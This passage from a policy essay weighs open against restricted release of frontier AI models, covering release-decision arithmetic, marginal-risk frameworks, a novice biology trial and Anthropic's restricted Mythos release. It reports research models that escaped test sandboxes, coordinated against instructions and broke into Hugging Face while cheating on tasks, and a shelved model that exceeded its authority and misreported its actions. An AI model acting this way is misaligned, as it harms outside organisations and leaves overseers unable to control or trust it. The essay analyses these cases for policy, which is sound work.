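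But the third premise requires only a temporary delay, because a flaw repaired during those months stays repaired. Lambert accepts this and calls the gap between closed and open models a "total blessing" because it gives people time to see what the most advanced systems can do while a useful open ecosystem survives behind them. The objection works only against a developer that withholds a model and does nothing with the time.

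Lambert also argues that a downloadable equivalent would be less dramatic than it sounds, because few people could run it. He guessed in April 2026 that a model like Claude Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters, while the largest open models had about 1 trillion. Serving it would take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 processors and cost around $10,000 a day, and it might still be slow. He asked readers not to treat these numbers as established fact. He thinks such a release would give a better tool to the best attackers, but not to teenagers with an internet connection.

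If he is right, the delay lasts longer for amateurs than for professionals, since amateurs must also wait for the model to become cheap. That supports the third premise. It also weakens the case against publishing weights, because the first to use them would be the well-funded attackers who are hardest to stop anyway.

However, the cost of running the model is a weak barrier to organised crime. A gang that runs it for a week would spend about $70,000, which is a reasonable investment if it hopes for a ransom of several million. Not every attacker has to run the model either, because once someone has used it to write an exploit, others can copy the exploit for free.

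How well open models will keep up with closed ones is also uncertain. Lambert thinks they catch up sooner on benchmarks than in varied real work, so the lag measured on benchmarks may be shorter than the real one. He expects a smaller gap in cybersecurity than elsewhere, because much of the skill comes from writing code, and anyone can train a model on the enormous amount of public code. Withholding a model may lengthen the lag slightly, since rivals can't train on its answers.

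### Why one developer is enough

All of this assumes that one board makes the decision, but several companies can build models of similar ability, and a dangerous capability becomes available when the first of them releases it.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the resulting problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when any member of a group can act alone, the act affects everyone, and each member judges separately whether it is a good idea. The person who acts is then likely to be the one who most overestimated the act's value.

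Suppose releasing a model is worth −1 to society. Each developer makes an honest estimate of that value, with random errors whose standard deviation is 1, and releases the model if the estimate is above zero. That requires an overestimate of more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time. If five developers decide independently, the chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%.

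The opposite mistake becomes very rare. If release is worth +1, a single developer wrongly withholds the model 16% of the time, but all five do so in only about one case in 10,000. The group therefore errs heavily towards release, even though no developer is greedy or careless.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that members of such a group talk to one another, discount their own judgement, or defer to a common decision. A developer could discount its judgement by requiring a higher estimated value before it releases a model. If all five developers raise that threshold from zero to 0.83, the chance that a harmful model gets out falls to 16%, the same as for a single developer with a threshold of zero. A model worth +1 would still reach the public about 98.5% of the time.

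Acting alone achieves much less.

| Developers who apply the higher bar | Chance that someone releases the harmful model |
|---|---|
| None of the five | 58% |
| One | 52% |
| Four | 27% |
| All five | 16% |

These calculations assume that developers' errors are independent, which is probably false. Developers read the same research, run similar tests and hire one another's staff. If half of the variation in their errors comes from shared sources, the chance that at least one of five releases the harmful model is about 41% rather than 58%, and if their errors are identical, the curse disappears.

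Commercial pressure makes release more likely, because a company that profits from a release may count its own gain as part of the benefit to society. If that adds half a point to every developer's estimate, each developer releases the harmful model 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one does rises to 84%.

Leading companies held models back in the autumn of 2026, which might suggest that they now lean towards caution. Fear of a scandal could easily lower each company's estimate by half a point instead of raising it. Even then, the chance that at least one of five companies releases the harmful model would be 29%, because any one of them can release it however careful the other four are.

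The companies themselves seem to believe something like the fourth premise. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI has called for common industry standards so that firms that take longer to test their systems don't lose out to faster ones, and that OpenAI said its own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company has an interest in slowing its rivals, so the request proves little about its motives, but it is what one would expect from a developer that has noticed how little it can achieve alone.

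Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. He suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower perplexity means better prediction, and he argues that surprising new abilities have tended to appear as it falls. Developers would agree on a perplexity limit and promise not to go below it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

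A shared limit would be the right kind of remedy for the curse because it would replace five separate estimates with one, but developers would have to measure the same thing. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Smaller tokens are easier to predict. Suppose two models each have a total error of 1.2 per word, but one uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other uses 1.5. Their errors per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second model looks closer to the limit even though it predicts words no better. Measuring the error per letter would remove this difference. Pachocki did say the limits should also rest on other measurements.

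A shared rule can also block models that are worth releasing. If any one of five separate bodies can refuse a release, the same arithmetic applies with the signs reversed, and they block a model worth +1 in 58% of cases. The curse is an argument for deciding together, and it supports restriction only where each developer can release a model on its own.

### Models that stay inside the company

Keeping a model from the public also keeps it from criminals among the public, which makes the fifth premise seem almost too obvious to need a defence. But developers use a model before they release it, and they may keep using it even if they decide not to release it.

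OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in mainly to a research model that it had never intended to release. To measure the cybersecurity abilities of several models, the company tested them with weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products. The models escaped the isolated computers on which the test ran, communicated when they were supposed to work separately, and broke into other organisations' systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, played a smaller part.

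No person had directed the attack. OpenAI found that the models were mainly trying to cheat on their tasks, many of which they could not solve honestly, and that earlier training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. Axios reported that one internal team had noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access weeks before the break-in, and that employees who investigated a later security alert decided there was no need to stop the test.

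This incident shows that an unreleased model can harm the public. It also shows that outsiders may learn little about such models. The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

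OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September, after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor. The model sometimes exceeded its authority without checking back, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

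Advocates of precaution want a high bar for release, and here it worked as intended. But if the bar for users is particularly high, the bar for OpenAI's own staff is presumably lower. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company also kept the underlying base model for future generations of GPT-6, and planned to investigate the problems and train better behaviour. That is a sensible way to repair a model, but it means that cancelling the product did not end work on the system behind it.

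*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Some people wanted the companies to reserve such models for their own use, while others wanted them to stop training new ones.

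The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot easily check their claims about what the models can do. But the first group's proposal is worth testing because it applies the fifth premise directly. If the models are difficult to control even in internal tests, as the sources said, keeping them inside the company protects the public from criminals who would misuse them, but not from the models themselves. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of a model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use carry risks.

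Withholding a model can reduce total risk even if it makes the company's own use riskier. Suppose that public misuse carries 10 units of risk and the company's own use carries 4. Releasing the model creates 14 units of risk, while withholding it leaves only the 4. Without outside customers to complain or outside researchers to test the model, the company may then become less careful, and internal risk might rise from 4 to 6. Withholding would still be safer by 8 units. It would increase total risk only if it added more than 10 units of internal risk.

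That could happen if the company used the withheld model to build its successors. The risk would then grow with each generation while the public saw none of them, so withholding the model from sale may prevent only its less dangerous use. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the change.

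Anthropic has begun to treat internal use as a separate risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes a law built on five principles, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself. The company announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* noted that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, so the company's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he recommended. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

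That last number shows that a delay can produce real repairs, as the third premise predicts. It also suggests how many weaknesses a leading developer may have while already running powerful models. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

A rule about release cannot address these risks, because it takes effect too late. A company can also avoid having to show that a model is safe by never releasing it. Amodei now wants risk assessments to cover models that companies use only internally, as Scripps News reported, and wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes both ideas but doubts that they will bind a company that wants to evade them. He argues that a developer could game a risk report, and that the companies have so far given evaluators less access than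 employees have, partly to protect their trade secrets.

Pachocki would move the burden of proof earlier. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he says that developers should have tested the safety case for an advanced model, the reasoned argument that it is safe enough, before anyone uses it. That would apply the precautionary stance inside the company, but developers learn what a model can do mostly by running it, so they cannot finish the safety case before running any tests. The tests also carry risk, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a safety test at the time. A developer can start with the least dangerous tests, on computers with no connection to the outside world, and require stronger evidence before each step that gives the model more freedom.

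## The argument for openness by default

Daniel can accept much of Ruth's case and still vote to open a model. His own argument has five premises:

1. The only risk that counts against a release is the harm it adds to what people could do anyway.
2. Restriction harms the people who go without the model.
3. Outsiders need access to find out what is wrong with a model.
4. Restriction concentrates power in a few firms.
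5. Society can protect itself in other ways, such as repairing software and screening orders for dangerous materials.

If releasing a model openly adds little harm, restricting it causes a lot, and other defences work, then a board that can't tell whether the model is dangerous should release it openly.

### What a release adds

A downloadable model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. A model that alarms researchers when they study it alone may not alarm them once they compare it with the internet. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for assessing this added, or marginal, risk, which they adapted from how security specialists analyse threats. They applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws, which is what Ruth and Daniel's flaw-finder does.

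| Step | Question | Answer for flaw-finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Hackers, small groups or states would look for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw |
| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Layers of security, maintainers who run the same tools, and rewards for reporting flaws |
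| Marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of attackers using them successfully for this |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Yes, because models also improve defensive testing and defenders know their own systems |
| Assumptions | What does the answer depend on? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them, and better models don't upset the balance |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop could already produce such images, but open models let people without any skill make them of a specific person, and victims had already suffered clear harm. The framework therefore doesn't always favour release.

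Events since 2024 have weakened the answer for flaw-finding. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which argues against restricting open models, reports that GLM 5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, nearly matched leading American models on flaw-finding tests within weeks of its release in June 2026. Hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to strip its safety controls. This doesn't prove that anyone has used it in a successful attack, but attackers now have a capable open model.

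The last row of the table is also a problem for Daniel. The low estimate assumes that defenders have better access to the best tools than attackers do, and one way to ensure that is to give defenders the newest models before everyone else.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked left out part of the analysis. They stressed that the studies weren't wrong, but were insufficient to show that open models add risk. Daniel would treat this gap as a reason to release, and Ruth as a reason to wait. The framework can identify the missing evidence, but it doesn't determine who should lose out until that evidence is available. Its designers say it can't settle a release decision alone, because it doesn't weigh the benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

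A further objection is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose each of ten releases makes attacks 10% more likely to succeed than the release before it. Each developer can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have multiplied the success rate by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's in biology measures the total, but not how much withholding the tenth model would help when the other nine are already available. A board deciding on a single release needs the marginal figure, while a government planning protection for its hospitals should look at the total.

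### A laboratory trial with novices

For biological weapons, some of the best evidence on marginal risk comes from an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but didn't give them instructions for doing it.

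The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% of people grew the cells successfully, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and people who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

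With only nine finishers, the main result is weak evidence. If AI made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four of the nine came from the AI group was about 25%. If AI doubled a person's chance of finishing, about two-thirds of finishers should have come from that group, and the chance of exactly four was about 10%. Someone who started out thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now give the doubling a chance of 10 in 35, or about 29%. That is down from 50%, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and they calculated that with so few, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

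They also warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Newer models are more capable than the ones in the trial, and novices may get better at using them. On the other hand, the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

A small effect can still matter if the harm is large enough. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that a novice causes an outbreak costing $1 trillion. Multiplying that chance by 1.4 adds an expected cost of $400 million a year. Daniel's first premise is right about what to measure, but the trial doesn't show that it is close to zero.

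### Who goes without

When a company withholds a model, defenders lose a way to find flaws. It also obstructs research, as Kapoor and colleagues explain. Some scientists need a model without filters, for example to simulate how people behave online, including abusively. Others can't repeat an experiment after a company retires the model they used. Hospitals and banks may be unable to send confidential records to another company's servers, so they need a model they can run themselves.

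Small firms mostly adapt other people's models. The AI Frontiers guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts more than 160,000 modified versions of Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Developers in poorer countries have the least influence over who gets access. R Street argues that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi won't wait for Washington to settle its policies and will use whatever models are available, which are increasingly Chinese.

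These examples show that people use open models, but not how much they would lose without them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of the economic value of open-weight models. The closest figure they cite is an estimate that all open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits that restriction prevents.

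That seems too pessimistic, at least for defenders. The loss is how much more people achieve with the model than with the next best tool. If a developer's programme for defenders has more qualified applicants than places, the developer could choose among them by lottery, then compare how many flaws the winners and losers repaired.

Researchers can also use an interruption in service to estimate the benefits of access to AI tools. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street. Suppose that projects relying on the two models usually repaired 100 flaws a week but managed only 70 during the shutdown, while similar projects using other tools went from 100 to 95. The shutdown would then have prevented about 25 repairs a week in the first group, or about 64 over the 18 days. These figures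 are invented, but researchers could get real ones from maintainers' public records. The method would miss slower losses, such as a discovery that a biologist would have made two years later.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is a measurement of this kind. A tool that helps novices grow cells six days sooner is useful to students for the same reason it is worrying in a terrorist's hands, so anyone who counts the trial's figure of 1.4 as a risk of release should also count it as a benefit.

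Ruth can reply that vetted access would spare many of these people. Vetted access works well for a large software company but less well for a school or small hospital with no security staff to apply for it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 sequel for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan give this reason for calling Anthropic's Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

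Substitutes create a difficulty for both sides, because the closer other models come to the withheld one, the less withholding it harms users and the less it stops attackers. R Street argues both that restriction fails, because security firms matched some of Mythos's results with older open models, and that it does serious damage. Both can be true only if attackers find substitutes more easily than ordinary users do. That is plausible when comparing a skilled criminal gang with a school, but much less so when comparing a lone amateur with a software company.

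### Scrutiny from outside

A customer of a hosted service sees only the model's answers, but someone with the weights can examine the calculations that produce them, look for hidden behaviour and test the model without the company's permission. AI Frontiers adds that a business can check a downloaded model for concealed faults before building a product on it. Kapoor and colleagues support this premise but note that some research also requires the training data, which developers of open models often keep private, and that access does not guarantee that anyone will scrutinise the model.

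Researchers could study a model closely on the developer's own computers, without a release of the weights. This would meet most scientific needs, but the developer would decide who gets access and what they may examine. OpenAI, for example, asked the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in to examine only one week of events. A researcher with the weights could have studied the model without an invitation, but the weights alone would not have revealed the company's logs or decisions.

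Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have long justified building powerful models by arguing that nobody can understand the risks without access to the best systems. That makes it awkward for them to deny that outsiders need the same access. But the premise supports deep access for many independent researchers, not necessarily for everyone. It supports publishing the weights only if companies refuse to give researchers that access.

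### The people with the full model

Howard, who also wrote the 2019 essay setting out a case for releasing GPT-2, makes concentration of power his main argument. He was responding to a proposal to license the most capable models, and his reasoning goes as follows:

- A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm.
- A regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service.
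- The people inside the company still have the full model, and can use it to build better ones.
- If AI becomes extremely powerful, they will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them.
- Other people who want power will try to steal the model, train their own or take over the company.

Howard also argues that the licensing proposal is a mistake however powerful AI turns out to be. If AI is only moderately powerful, ordinary law can deal with the harm and licensing is unnecessary. If it is the most powerful technology in history, licensing puts it in the hands of a few companies.

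The second half of the dilemma has become more realistic since 2023. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly wanted the companies to reserve their strongest models for their own use, which is almost exactly what Howard feared. But his conclusion follows only if publishing the weights would make people safer, and a technology that is dangerous in the hands of a few companies may be more dangerous in the hands of every criminal who can afford to run it. Howard answers that most people would use it to create and protect. That is probably true, but it is enough only if they can undo the harm others do with it, and they couldn't undo a pandemic.

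Open weights also spread power less evenly than the argument suggests. Many more companies could afford to run a leading model than to train one, so publishing the weights would increase competition between companies, but most individuals could afford neither. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to have little effect on the concentrated markets for chips and computing power. AI Frontiers, which warns that restriction will create "digital feudalism", concedes that only a few wealthy firms may be able to build frontier models, and that those firms may eventually stop sharing them. Users could keep the models already released but would still depend on those firms for new ones.

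One argument for openness is that a company or a government can switch off a hosted service in a day. Another is that openness allows more variety among models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and argue that if many products depend on one AI model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all.

Howard would regulate the use of AI instead of its development. People who did harm with a model would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass an audit. He argues that a model can't do harm until somebody uses it, so developing one isn't dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing, is strong evidence against separating development from use.

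### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most detailed case for relying on other protections. They start by noting that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. An attacker who wants an employee's password might ask one model to summarise the employee's public posts and another to write a friendly email. Neither request is malicious by itself, and the second looks like marketing. Accepting both requests would help the attacker, but refusing them would annoy honest users.

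Advocates of openness want the main defences placed where the attack arrives. Email filters can catch a phishing message, the browser can block the fake website, and the operating system can limit what an attacker can reach with a stolen password. In biology, suppliers can screen orders for dangerous genetic material. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI, or who use a model that no Western company controls.

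In their sequel, Kapoor and Narayanan support this with a historical example. Programs that find flaws by feeding software random input have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions were painful. At one time, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also accept that restricting advanced AI might help in the short run, and that governments have been bad at investing in resilience because it takes money and cooperation between many agencies.

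This last admission considerably weakens the fifth premise. The fact that society could protect itself in other ways is a reason to build those protections, but it supports releasing a model today only if they already exist. An underfunded hospital may not have them.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious. It agrees that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as more developers build it, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones, but it recommends adaptation as a complement to them. Markus Anderljung, one of its co-authors, argues with Hazell in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restricting some abilities will probably become more necessary as systems improve. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI may not behave like earlier technologies. Its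 author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but mostly because AI is not normal, which makes it especially important not to slow down defenders while attackers speed up.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), argues that restriction can't last. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but reproducing a fixed level of ability gets much cheaper. If the first model that can help a novice attack a power grid costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year, a similar model will cost about $1.2 million after four years. A government that began by watching a few large companies would then have to watch thousands of small ones, and eventually anyone with a good computer. Toner thinks such a regime would be oppressive and ineffective.

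She favours modest delays to open releases because they lengthen what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first appearance of an ability and its wide availability. She wants governments to use that time to strengthen infrastructure, screen orders for DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. She agrees with Ruth about modest delays, and disagrees only with people who want to withhold an ability indefinitely.

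Toner admits the buffer may be too short. Maintainers can repair many software flaws within months, but a new vaccine programme or a network for detecting diseases may take years. If open models trail by only a few months, her strategy offers much better protection against cyberattacks than against pathogens, unless governments begin preparing before the dangerous model exists. She also excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

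### Waiting for confident evidence

AI Frontiers argues from these premises that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that governments should restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce at lower cost. It would require them to weigh proven risks against benefits, with evidence that reaches a minimum level of confidence. The essay, published in August 2025, criticizes OpenAI and Meta, which it says were settling on publishing weaker models and keeping the best ones closed.

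Whether anyone could meet this standard before a first catastrophe depends on what counts as confident evidence. A clean record can't settle the question either way. If developers had published 50 powerful models without a disaster, the record would still be compatible with a 6% risk per release, because at that rate the chance of no disaster in 50 releases is about 5% (0.94⁵⁰). The essay also questions whether tests of a model's abilities reveal much about harm in the real world, so a high score might not be enough.

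A larger trial could help, but it would take time. Hong and colleagues would have needed roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as they had, for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Even their trial took eight months from its first session to publication, and open models might catch up with the tested ones in less time. No ethical trial can ask novices to make a real weapon, either. A strict version of the standard would therefore probably not be met for pathogens until after the first attack.

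Cyberattacks are different because they vary widely in scale. A model that could eventually disable a power grid will probably help somebody rob a small company first, and investigators can learn from the robbery. The standard could therefore work for cybersecurity if governments look for smaller incidents and the model's abilities don't jump too far at once.

The essay's treatment of confidence is also flawed. It describes risk as the product of probability, consequence and confidence, which implies that doubtful estimates should count for less. Suppose one tester puts the chance of a $200 billion disaster at 0.1% and an equally credible tester puts it at 2%. The average is 1.05%, so the expected loss is $2.1 billion. Multiplying by a confidence of 10% would reduce this to $210 million, although the disaster is no less likely. If doubt justified this discount, it should also apply to the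 benefits of openness, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can measure reliably.

The essay's concessions suggest a more workable version. The essay would accept, if necessary, compulsory testing by independent evaluators before release, with the results shared with government institutes. A government could announce in advance which results would justify restriction, such as a model taking over a realistic copy of a hospital network without help. Such tests can provide evidence of danger before anyone gets hurt. This would still be openness by default, because the developer could publish unless the tests went badly.

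### Opening in tiers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a position between the two defaults, in which developers release a model more openly the safer they have shown it to be. Anyone could still download most models. Developers would offer a more dangerous model only to credentialed researchers, or let people experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment from which they can't copy the weights. Safety institutes would set common thresholds and testing methods.

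The proposal draws on both arguments, though more heavily on Ruth's.

| Premise | Position in the tiered proposal |
|---|---|
| Some misuse would be severe | Accepts it, mainly as a forecast about future models |
| Developers cannot recall weights | Accepts it |
| Delay gives defenders time | Accepts it, and sees a narrow window for preparation |
| Separate decisions lead to too much release | Largely accepts it, since one company can publish what another thinks too dangerous |
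| Withholding lowers the risk | Accepts it for the most capable models |
| Only marginal risk counts | Does not adopt it; the developer must show that release is safe |
| Restriction harms those who go without | Accepts it, while noting that the evidence is limited |
| Outsiders need access | Accepts it, but would often provide access without publication |
| Restriction concentrates power | Gives it little weight |
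| Society can protect itself in other ways | Accepts this as an addition to restriction, not a replacement |

The Centre for Future Generations sides with Ruth on the burden of proof for advanced models, since it wants them opened only when there is credible evidence that developers can control the risks. It says that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. That is slightly too strong, because a clean record is weak evidence of safety. It also admits that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them, an outcome Howard would regard as the danger itself.

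The middle tier is the hardest to make work. The Centre compares it with medical databases such as UK Biobank, which share records only with approved researchers who promise to protect them. But one careless or dishonest researcher can make a model permanently public, as the LLaMA leak showed. A sandbox largely avoids this problem but lets the developer control what researchers can examine, so someone else would have to set the terms of access.

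## Claude Mythos and the restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic adopted something close to that middle tier when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and offered it to only about 50 organisations, solely for cybersecurity work. As OpenAI had done with GPT-2, Anthropic withheld the model before anyone had misused it. There is much more evidence for judging this restriction than there was for GPT-2, because Anthropic published running totals of the flaws its models found, outsiders tested the model, and a filtered successor went on public sale nine weeks later.

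### The claims of 7 April

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and often write working exploits for them, with very little human help. Anthropic reasoned that general access would speed up attackers, so it decided to give defenders access first.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

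Classifiers sorted the partners' requests into three groups: prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm; high-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit; and ordinary dual uses, such as looking for flaws. Anthropic monitored all three but blocked nothing, relying on vetting instead of filters so that defenders it trusted could work freely. It planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones in a model for the public.

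Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from the model as low. Anthropic had seen the worrying ability at work, unlike the developers who could not rule out that a model was dangerous, and it restricted the model to prevent harms below its own catastrophic thresholds. But because no written rule required the restriction, Anthropic had no written criteria for ending it, beyond a general promise to release such models once the safeguards were good enough.

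The restriction also didn't apply to Anthropic's own staff, who had been using an early version widely since 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review. Anthropic called the finished model its best-behaved so far but thought it probably posed the greatest risk of harmful behaviour, because people give a more capable model harder work and supervise it less.

### How much better it was at attacking

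Withholding Mythos Preview could protect people only if attackers could do more with it than with models already on sale. The evidence that they could is strongest for writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie noted in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

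Despite their large number, the successful exploits varied little. In the system card's version of the test, the model received 50 groups of crashes in an old version of Firefox with some of its defences removed, and had to use one to read and copy a secret file. Nearly every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

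That drop supports giving defenders a head start, since repairing two flaws would have stopped most of the attacks. It is less reassuring about the model itself, because picking the two best flaws out of 50 groups was part of the task, and an attacker needs only one that works. Attempts are also easy to repeat. If each has a 4.4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 has a 1 − 0.956⁵⁰, or about 89%, chance of succeeding at least once.

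The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack. The model completed the Institute's 32-step simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and later in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to prove an improvement. If the nine successes were spread randomly across the 20 attempts, at least six would fall in the later ten about 18% of the time. Completing the attack at all was still notable, and in May Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of the Institute's simulations from start to finish.

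The system card summarises other outside tests, which suggested that the model could attack a small company's network by itself if the security was weak. The networks in these tests were simulated and had no active defenders. The model failed to find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security specialist, compares Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which the public could already use. The two performed about equally on most tests of general hacking. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, Mythos Preview used 16 to 18 of 41 flaws to take full control, while GPT-5.5 used one or two. The restriction therefore kept a real and rather specific ability from the public.

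### Finding flaws with smaller models

The advantage in finding flaws is less clear. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes experiments at Aisle, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Aisle took two of Anthropic's showcase examples, isolated the relevant code and showed it to eight small or cheap models. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

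Mythos Preview had to search a large body of code for the right place to look, while Aisle gave the small models the right function, an explanation of its role and, for OpenBSD, a strong hint about the kind of mistake. Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not show that small models could find and exploit such flaws from start to finish. He argues that a well-designed system could do the searching and pass functions to cheap models one at a time.

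That works only if the cheap models don't also flag sound code. After a reader's challenge, Aisle tested six models on the FreeBSD function before and after its repair, running each model three times on each version. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the broken version, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired one. If ten of 10,000 functions were flawed, a model with those error rates would report all ten, along with about 6,660 false alarms.

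The true rate is probably lower, since a function that has just been repaired looks more suspicious than most code. One of the six models made no mistakes, but a model that raised a false alarm half the time would still pass three such runs one time in eight.

Semgrep, another security company, made the task more realistic. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, it gave several models the files containing the two flaws, along with tools, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. The contrast with Aisle's eight out of eight suggests that success depends heavily on what a model is told.

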